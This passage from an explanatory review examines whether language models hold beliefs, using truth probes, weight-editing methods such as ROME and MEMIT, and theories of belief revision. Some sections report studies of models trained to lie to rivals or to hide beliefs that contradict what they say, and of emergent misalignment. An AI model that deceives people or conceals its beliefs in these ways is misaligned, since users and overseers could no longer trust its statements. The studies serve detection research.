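|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.9 |
| Surat is in India | 0.8 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.7 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.3 |

The belief survives three of the four cases, so its graded stability is 0.75. If "Paris is in France" stayed above 0.5 in all four, its stability would be 1.

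In the real experiment, each belief about a city was tested against about 1,200 other statements, so one contradiction would lower its score by less than 0.001. Yet average stability for cities was 0.88 in a typical model, which means roughly 140 statements pushed the average belief below the threshold, and hardly any of them could have contradicted it. A rational person wouldn't doubt that Oslo is in Norway after hearing that Surat is in India, so most of the instability probably comes from unrelated text disturbing the probe's result. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that contexts irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed the output of truth probes.

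Typical scores were lower for medicines (0.71) and words (0.74). As with LSS, stability was not consistently related to the number of parameters or layers.

#### Nearly coherent probabilities

Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for $P$, $x$ and "Given $x$, $P$" are consistent with each other. In the three-valued logic they use, "Given $x$, $P$" is true only if $P$ is true and $x$ isn't false, so it can't be more probable than $P$. A model that assigns 0.90 to $P$ and 0.92 to "Given $x$, $P$" breaks this rule slightly.

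Very few pairs were exactly coherent. In every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21% satisfied all four required conditions. But most violations were small. In a typical model, the median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words.

Exact coherence is a strict test because tiny measurement errors break it. But near coherence may be too easy to achieve, because the researchers used the same three-valued logic to label the sentences that trained the second probe. A probe that learned those labels well would tend to give nearly coherent probabilities even if the model never combined the statements itself. So the result is weak evidence that the model has a coherent set of credences.

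#### Beliefs under challenge

The strongest test of graded stability uses the model's own answers. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities according to the probe but differed in stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and then a simulated user expressed doubt three times, with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer changed on average from one round to the next, ignoring direction. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.85, then to 0.90, then to 0.80, the changes were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, for an average of 0.083.

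The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, but the typical differences were small: 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below it in one. The 36 results are not independent, because related models judged the same statements. The measure also ignores direction, so an answer that became more confident under challenge counts as having moved.

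Graded stability therefore seems to reflect something about how firmly a model holds a belief that the belief's probability doesn't, but it's a weak guide to any single answer. It could still be useful after an edit. If "Darrieux's mother tongue was English" had a high probability but was much less stable than the model's other beliefs, the edit would have produced a more fragile state than ordinary training does.

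### When true and false change places

A fact's representation can also change during a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and subtracted its score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. A negative difference means the probe scored the wrong answer as more factual.

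The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The difference became negative even for basic science. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labeling the true answer as factual. A probe that detected only the expected answer would fail on half of this training data.

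The new probes also reversed in longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the probes scored wrong answers about its topic as more factual than right ones, while scores on general science questions were mostly unaffected. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts. The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result because people disagree about some of the right answers on consciousness.

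### A changed belief or a role

One reading is that the model's beliefs changed. Its answers and internal representations changed together, and the improved probe had been trained so that its output would not change when the model was simply told to answer falsely. In Goldstein's terms, the agent in the chakra conversation may have talked itself into a set of false beliefs.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer a second reading, that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. Their best evidence comes from a conversation in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The representations switched back and forth depending on which copy's turn it was. On this reading, the switching need not mean that the model's beliefs changed, just as a person who argues both sides of a question for practice doesn't change their mind with every speech.

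Some of their other evidence fits both readings. Science fiction stories shifted the representations much less than conversations did, but people also don't usually adopt beliefs from stories they know are fiction. Adding an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier claims about chakras partly restored the original pattern. Someone stepping out of a role or noticing a mistake might show the same change.

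Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several ways of giving a model a different worldview. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used truth probes on false claims those figures would have accepted, like the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely.

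The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe scale runs from 0 for an average false statement to 1 for an average true one. The last two columns show how often the model defended a false claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a later question.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
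| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, and its probe figure covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities, so the rows aren't fully comparable. Still, training a model to answer as Darwin changed what it wrote far more than how the probe classified the claims. Prompting it to play a character had little effect on the probe's classifications either, so in that setting the model could play the role while still representing the character's errors as mostly false.

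This complicates the idea that representations of truth follow the model's current role. If they always did, prompting the model to play Darwin should have reversed them too. Sturgeon and colleagues took their main measurements at the end of statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took theirs at the model's own "Yes" or "No". But moving the statements into the model's turn didn't change Sturgeon and colleagues' results much, so this difference probably doesn't fully explain why the two groups' results differ. A long conversation in which the model has already affirmed strange claims may have a stronger effect than a description of a character.

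A researcher could distinguish the readings by giving the model a task outside the role, such as helping to edit a medical textbook after the chakra conversation. If the model kept using the false claims there, that would favor a changed belief, at least for that conversation. If it returned to standard medicine, that would support the role reading. The same test would work on an edited model.

### Whether probes return the researchers' own labels

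The evidence from probes depends on what they measure. A supervised probe learns to reproduce the labels that researchers give it, and it may do so using a pattern that only correlates with truth, such as how common a statement is or which answer suits the situation. On this objection, researchers credit the model with a concept of truth that they supplied through the labels.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe for truth can fail. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give always have the same label, so the probe could learn either. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that had learned the answer would get the true value wrong.

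Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Each probe's score is how often it ranked a case with the value 1 above a case with the value 0, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the true value. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the value, so the probe may only have found a copy of the prompt's text.

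Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training is a similar remedy, and it rules out the simplest version of the objection. Their probe could still rely on a pattern that matches the truth in ordinary and opposite-day prompts but not in a long role-play. A further test would be to train a probe on role-play conversations as well, labeled with the true answers, and apply it to new conversations. If the probe still identified the true answers about chakras, the model would have kept that information even while answering falsely.

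They also tried a method that finds a direction without truth labels, by looking for one that gives consistent results for the "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question. The directions it found also often reversed on the topic of the conversation. But they kept only the 70 of 100 runs that classified general questions well, and selecting those runs required labels. After long conversations, the method also often failed on general questions, so it offers only limited support.

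Shi and colleagues' measures, LSS and KTS, use neither the model's answers nor labels for which answers are correct, though researchers still decide which questions concern the same fact. To check LSS, Shi and colleagues replaced a fact with another of the same kind, which changed LSS by 0.44 to 0.47. Rewordings and other changes that kept the fact changed it by only 0.12 to 0.27. Because LSS and KTS don't use correctness labels, they can't show whether a stable representation is true or false.

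Dies and colleagues use labels, but they treat the probe's classification as what the model believes, so a false statement can count as a belief. They put all statements about the same city, medicine or word in either the training data or the test data, so the probe can't just memorize them. A second type of probe gave broadly similar results, while a third gave weaker ones. Their challenge experiment is the most useful control because it looks at changes in the model's answers, which don't come from the probe.

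Probes may be least reliable on models that hide their beliefs, which is where they would be most useful. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

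Editing also changes a model in ways that a probe's training data may not cover. If a probe classifies "Darrieux's mother tongue was English" as true after an edit, the edit has changed more than the word the model predicts at the end of one sentence. To show that the edit changed a belief, researchers would still need evidence that the model uses the state the probe detects.

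## What edits to the weights change

ROME can make a model say that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English by changing a single matrix in one layer. If that matrix held the model's only representation of the fact, the edit could amount to changing a belief. But the new answer could also come from a strong signal that overrides the old answer, or from a new link between her name and the word "English". The arithmetic of the edit helps distinguish these possibilities.

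### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing to decide where to edit. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses some of the information about which subject it is reading, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
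3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but set one internal state, at one token and one layer, back to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that state is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 with noise and 0.45 after the restoration, the restored state has an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The state therefore carries much of the information the model needs.

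Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which is why ROME edits an MLP block there.

### How ROME writes a new answer

ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP block, $W$, as a memory. When the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, the first half of the block produces a vector $k$, called the key. Multiplying the key by $W$ gives the block's output, called the value. The edit changes $W$ so that one key produces a new value.

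To find the key for Darrieux, the algorithm runs the model on her name after 50 short random texts and averages the results, because the words before a name affect its key. It then searches for a value $v$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "English". The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that she remains an actress. Finally, it changes the matrix:

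$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, and of all the matrices that do this, $\hat{W}$ disturbs the values of the other stored keys the least. It still disturbs some of them. The value for any other key $k'$ changes by

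$$\hat{W}k' - Wk' = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}\,(v - Wk)$$

so each key receives some share of the change intended for Darrieux.

For example, suppose keys and values have two dimensions and $C$ is the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. Let $k = (1, 0)$, with old value $Wk = (2, 0)$ and new value $v = (0, 3)$, so the intended change is $(-2, 3)$. Another prompt, whose key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, receives a share of $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, so its value changes by $(-1.2, 1.8)$. A prompt whose key is $(0, 1)$ receives none of the change.

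We want the second key's share to be close to 1 if the key comes from a reworded question about Darrieux, and close to 0 if it comes from a question about Montesquieu. At the edited layer, how far the new fact reaches depends only on how similar the keys are. The formula doesn't represent what follows from Darrieux having grown up speaking English.

Rewording a prompt can therefore weaken an edit. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the keys for 500 prompts with the keys for their rewordings in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to about 0.50 in layer 25. If the keys have the same length, this similarity equals the share in the simple case above. In one set of tests, edits in layer 5 carried over to a reworded question 92.5% of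 the time, compared with 31.7% for edits in layer 20.

Two later methods build on the same idea. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and solves for thousands of new facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that leave the values for a sample of other keys unchanged.

An edit of this kind can affect more than the target word. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he often worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. Given a different opening, it generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither physicians nor vaccines appeared in the edit. This is some evidence that the edit changed how the model represents Curie, but text about medicine often mentions both, so a strong link between his name and the topic could have the same effect.

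### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Causal tracing suggested that facts are stored in the middle layers, and the success of edits to those layers seemed to confirm this. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two results agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited each one in several layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

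Where tracing located a fact made almost no difference to how well an edit worked. The researchers scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME averaged 99% in layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and over 96% in every other layer they tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised that to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked on them.

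These scores are so close to perfect that they leave little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for paraphrases, for effects on other subjects, and for edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points in any variant. The experiments covered short English prompts and two fairly small models, so larger models might differ.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to what came before, so an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

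A successful edit in layer 6 is therefore no evidence that the model stored its old belief there. If the old information was somewhere else, the edit may have left it in place, which is a reason not to picture an edit as replacing one entry with another at a known address. The model could still have beliefs about individual facts, since a single belief could be spread over many layers.

### The old answer is still there

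Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that setting the same positions in the edited matrix to zero often undoes edits to different facts. They edited thousands of CounterFact facts with ROME or MEMIT. They then trained a single set of positions, which they call a mask, on 3,000 edits and tested it on others.

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7.2% of the time. With it, they preferred the old answer for 68% to 82% of the edits that the mask hadn't been trained on, depending on the model and method. For 60% to 78% of those edits, the most likely next word was the same as in the unedited model. The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix.

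A fixed pattern of zeros can't contain the answers to hundreds of new questions, so they must have come from the remaining weights. This is less surprising for ROME because it leaves the other layers unchanged, but those layers and the rest of the edited matrix were still enough to produce the old answer in most cases.

The edits seem to work by producing a stronger signal for the new answer than the model had for the original. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and the new answers averaged 0.87 after ROME. Holmov and colleagues found that later layers attend too heavily to the amplified signal from the edited layer, and that the mask removes this effect. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

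People also remember what they used to think, so a surviving trace of "French" doesn't by itself rule out a change of belief. The case for a change of belief is weaker if the old information still guides the model whenever the new signal is weak or absent. We can learn how often that happens by testing an edit's consequences, but not from the mask, because ordinary users don't delete weights.

### Ripple effects

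The best-known tests of this kind date from 2023 and used models that are now old. RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, checks six kinds of consequence. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| What the test checks | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is Nicholas's sibling |
| Further facts about the new answer | Nicholas's profession is one of the professions of Prince's siblings |
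| Descriptions that lead to the subject | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Other names for the subject | Nicholas is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

The scores include only edits that worked on the original prompt, and only questions whose answers the model already knew. Even so, weight edits averaged between 38% and 66%. They carried over to another name for the subject at least 86.8% of the time, but scored much lower on most of the other tests. Edits about popular subjects did especially badly on logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, the score was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because the model stores more connected facts about them.

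Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. This agrees with the later finding that models combine facts in the prompt more reliably than facts in their weights.

Holmov and colleagues argue that edits fail to spread because the old fact is only suppressed. The errors in RippleEdits only partly support this. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on each of three models, and the model gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it said something like "unknown", gave a wrong answer, or produced unrelated text. If the edits had changed one association and left the others intact, the model should mostly have given old answers. The edits also damaged the model's other answers, which is a fault of the method regardless of what the model believed before.

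The *MQuAKE* benchmark (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests chains of two to four facts. One item changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. It passes if it correctly answers at least one of three wordings of the question.

| Method on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chains answered | Chains answered with written steps |
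|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before the edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains but answered only about 40% of the questions. The edited models answered far fewer. Writing out the steps helped, but the edited models still did much worse than the original.

### Why edited facts fail in chains

ROME's use of keys explains part of this. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa, the tallest building in the world, from the United Arab Emirates to Spain, and a user asks which country the tallest building in the world is in. The edit responds to a key computed at the end of the name "Burj Khalifa", and the question doesn't contain that name. The model has to work out internally which building the user means, and by then the computation may already have passed the edited layer.

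He and colleagues tested this by editing GPT-J in different layers. If the edit changes the first fact in a chain, it should work better in an early layer, so that later layers can use the result. If it changes the second fact, it should work better in a late one. They also tried writing the same fact into six layers at once:

| Edited layers | Two-fact questions right, first fact edited | Two-fact questions right, second fact edited | Other subjects unaffected |
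|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The pattern fits the explanation. An unedited model presumably has this problem less, because training can leave information about a fact in several layers. Copying the edit into six layers raised the average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, though all of the gain came from edits to the second fact. The copying also ruined most answers about other subjects and made the model's writing very repetitive, so it is hard to describe the result as a model with one more false belief.

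The strength of the signal causes a different failure. After an edit that made a model name the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest building, the model might answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. When He and colleagues blocked the edited answer, the number of correct responses rose from 85 to 121 for edits in layer 5. In the unedited model, blocking the intermediate answer made almost no difference (121 to 125). So the edited model could often get from the new answer to the conclusion, but the new answer was so strong that the model gave it instead.

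### How far repairs help

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tried to change the parts of the model that use a fact as well as those that store it. Their method, MCircKE, first gives the model a question that chains several of the original facts together. It then finds the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that matter most for the answer, and trains only the parts of the model on those paths. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on MQuAKE:

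| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains answered |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| MEMIT | 46.8% | 8.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7% | 9.5% |
| CaKE (training on practice questions) | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% |

On GPT-J the advantage over CaKE was smaller, at 59.3% against 56.3%. A comparison on GPT-2 Large suggests that it matters which parts of the model are trained. Training the selected paths gave 67.7% on chains, while training an equal number of randomly chosen connections gave 15.1%. Training only the MLP blocks gave 26.0%, and training the whole model gave 39.3%.

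The edited model may also use the new fact as an intermediate step. After edits to the first fact in a chain, Zhao and colleagues converted the model's internal vectors into rankings of possible words. In the final layer, the median rank of the new intermediate answer improved from 1,072 to 34.

These improvements make it harder to argue that weight edits only teach a model to say a word. But the method finds its paths using the original version of the chain that is later tested, which provides some advance information about which inference will be needed. A person who changes their mind about where WALL-E's creator works doesn't need to know in advance which questions will come up. Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects mainly with two general benchmarks, on which scores moved by about 0.1 and 0.24 percentage points. Those benchmarks could easily miss damage to answers about similar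 subjects, which was heavy when He and colleagues edited six layers at once.

### Negated sentences

The harshest criticism of weight edits concerns much simpler questions. Liu and colleagues ran their test with negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", on two models, using nine editing methods and 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. They counted an answer only if it exactly matched the edit's target. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were:

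| Dataset | Target after a plain prompt | Target after a negated prompt | Target likelier than the old answer after a negated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCF (from CounterFact) | 98.2% | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | |
| WCF | 77.5% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 92.0% |

(ZsRE doesn't supply an old answer to compare.)

They also taught the model negated versions of the MCF facts, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue was *not* English. The model then completed 81.5% of the plain prompts with the target ("English" in Darrieux's case). They conclude that the edits link a name to a word and largely ignore the words in between.

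The way ROME and its successors work makes this plausible. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the model reaches "Darrieux", it hasn't yet processed "is" or "is not", so the key is identical in both sentences and the edited layer produces the same output. "Not" can only have an effect later, by changing how the model uses that output. The search for $v$ doesn't select for this, because its objective is to make "English" likely after one kind of sentence. The reversed edit has a similar explanation. The algorithm is given "English" as the target word and finds a value that makes the model produce it.

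#### Do unedited models do better?

This argument shows that the edited layer can't react to a later "not", but it doesn't show that edited facts behave differently from ordinary ones, since the rest of the model has the same problem with facts it learned in training. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models completed the negated sentences with their original answers, such as "French".

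Later work suggests that the rate would have been high. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight unedited models questions they could answer correctly, then asked negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models often still answered "Madrid":

| Unedited model | Same answer repeated, PopQA facts | Same answer repeated, RippleEdits facts | Average over all the benchmarks used |
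|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.7% | 86.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% | 39.7% |

After editing, Llama-3-8B gave the edit's target answer after 67% to 77% of negated MCF prompts, depending on the editing method. Llama 3.1-8B, a closely related model, repeats its own unedited answers after negated prompts about as often. The models, facts and prompt formats differ, so this isn't a proper baseline, but it makes the MCF result much weaker evidence that editing causes the failure. On this evidence, models handle negation roughly as badly for edited facts as for facts learned in training.

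The position of "not" can't be the whole explanation either. In "What is not the capital of Spain?" it comes before "Spain", so it can affect everything the model computes about Spain, and models still fail. Yoon and colleagues traced how negation works when it succeeds. The effect of "not" passes mainly through the words that set the type of answer ("the capital of") and reaches the last token in the middle layers. There it weakens the attention heads that retrieve the answer to the question without "not", while other components promote an alternative such as "Paris". If the first answer has strong support, the suppression may be too weak, and the models did repeat that answer more often when they had been more confident in it. ROME and MEMIT often make the new answer far more probable than the one it replaced, so an edited model might well handle "not" worse than an unedited one for this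 reason alone.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise reports that unedited models score poorly on negated prompts even though negation changes their internal computation. Edited models also react to "not", since adding the word in the MCF test cut the target's rate from 98.2% to 69.4%.

The WCF dataset doesn't fit the claim that every method fails on every dataset. With each of the nine methods, the edited Llama-3-8B produced the target after only 4.2% to 8.2% of negated WCF prompts, compared with 65% to 78% of plain ones. But the target was still likelier than the old answer in 76% to 81% of the negated cases, so the models must usually have written something other than either answer. A sentence that ends in "is not" can continue in many ways, for example with "known", so a low rate of "English" doesn't establish that the model used the negation to rule out English.

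Researchers could settle this by giving the same negated sentences to the same model before and after editing, and comparing edited facts with unedited facts on which the model's confidence is the same. Any remaining difference would be due to the edit.

### True or false

After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 93.4% of the MCF prompts with the target but labeled only 37.3% of the corresponding statements true in a true-or-false test by Liu and colleagues. The test contains no negation, so difficulty with "not" can't explain the gap.

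The way ROME computes its edit may again explain this. The search chooses $v$ so that "English" becomes the next word. In the true-or-false test, "English" is already in the sentence and the next word has to be "True", so the model must compare the language in the statement with the language it associates with Darrieux. The search does not optimize $v$ for this comparison.

The size of the gap depends on the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified 64.6% of the statements as true after MEMIT and 76.5% after AlphaEdit, so the edits often carried over to its judgments.

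The scoring also makes the exact figures hard to interpret. The researchers left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, which is reasonable, because the edit can't be credited with those answers. But they still counted it as a failure when the model's answer went from true to false. Every test statement was a newly implanted fact, so the right answer was always "True". The prompt told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, and a model that tends to answer "False" in that role would score badly whatever it had learned about Darrieux.

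Asking the edited Qwen model about the old fact as well would help. If it judged "English" false and "French" true, its old state would still determine its judgments while the edit determined its completions, much as the patchwork view predicts. If it judged both false, the edit might have weakened the old belief without adding a usable new one, or the model might be answering "False" to most statements.

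## Edits compared with rational belief revision

To say whether an edit revised a belief, we need to know how a rational thinker would respond to the same new information. Anyone who comes to believe that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English should obviously judge a plain statement of that claim true. It is harder to say how much more likely they should now think it is that she was born abroad. Philosophers and logicians have two main standards for answering such questions.

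### Full beliefs and degrees of belief

The AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. As the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, the set contains everything its members imply. Someone who accepts that Darrieux's mother tongue was French and that French is a Romance language therefore accepts that her mother tongue was a Romance language.

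*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes the two main operations in belief revision theory, contraction and revision. Contraction gives up a belief. Revision adds one and keeps the set consistent, which may mean giving up old beliefs first. Suppose someone believes that Darrieux's parents spoke only French to her, and that children first learn the language their parents speak to them. These beliefs imply that her first language was French, so accepting that it was English means giving up at least one of them, but logic doesn't determine which. Under the theory, the person should give up as little as possible. Philosophers have proposed many ways to decide what to give up, but Hase and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on the problems of model editing that none is generally accepted.

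Logicians also distinguish revision, which means learning more about an unchanged world, from update, in which the world has changed. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) traces this distinction to Katsuno and Mendelzon. An edit to Darrieux's mother tongue has to be a revision, because a person's first language never changes. An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome could be either. If engineers moved the tower last year, old photographs of it in Paris are genuine, but if it always stood in Rome, they are fakes. A triple of subject, relation and object doesn't specify which the developer means.

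AGM has no place for someone who is 80% sure. Bayesian theories give every claim a credence and change it according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the credence in a hypothesis $h$ before the evidence $e$ arrives, and $P(h \mid e)$ is the credence afterwards. If the evidence is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the odds on the hypothesis double.

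A common argument for Bayesian credences is that someone with other credences would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. This person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 100 cents if the first outcome happens, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. If they buy both, they pay 110 cents and get 100 back, whichever outcome happens. Hase and colleagues use Bayesian updating as their gold standard, but admit that it is often hard to apply.

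### Why the right result is hard to specify

The journal version of their paper describes 13 open problems, some of which would arise even if models had ordinary beliefs. One is that rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which sounds absurd. How strong that evidence is depends on how many objects we think are left to see. If every raven so far was black and the apple is the last unseen object in the world, seeing it settles the question, but if billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence.

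Likewise, whether an edited model should still place Darrieux's birth in France depends on its background beliefs about how common English-speaking families were there. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier editing study that checked a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions.

Many edits also leave several possible worlds open. If an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, they might both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from a third country. It isn't clear what probability the model should then give to "American" when asked for Obama's nationality. David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the real one, but it isn't clear which of these worlds is most similar. A Bayesian could calculate the probability from the credences held before the edit, but the right answer would then depend on the model's background beliefs again.

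Human judges can't always supply the missing answers. Suppose biologists discover a new species and we edit a model to say that it is a vertebrate. The probability that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about the new value. If half of them say 5% and half say 60%, the average represents nobody's view. Extreme edits are even harder to judge. If we edit a model to say that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the model should also say that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. Developers might want to test an editing method on its hardest cases, but nobody knows what the right consequences are in those cases.

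A rational agent should not try to trace every consequence of its beliefs. AGM assumes a thinker who sees all of those consequences at once. Real agents have limited time, and Hase and colleagues point out that an agent could spend all of it keeping its beliefs coherent and do nothing else. A model that misses a remote implication of an edit may therefore be no less rational than a person with limited time. But limited time does not justify misjudging a plain statement of the edited fact.

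### Edits without a source or an explanation

A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London will want to know who said so and whether they meant the tower in Seattle. An editing algorithm typically gets only the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", with no source or other indication of how strongly the model should believe the claim. Developers usually want a model to accept their edits but doubt some of what users tell it, and Hase and colleagues complain that the usual evaluations don't distinguish between these two situations.

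Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, studied what happens when an edit comes without an explanation. An edited model sometimes answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then denied this and said it is in Paris. Across five editing methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these reversals occurred in 4.1% to 29.3% of answers to direct questions, and more often when the question mentioned both cities.

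They then made an unedited model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, begin its answer with the false claim and continue from there. It contradicted the claim 95.6% of the time. When the prompt also contained an invented story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the tower and rebuild it in Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%.

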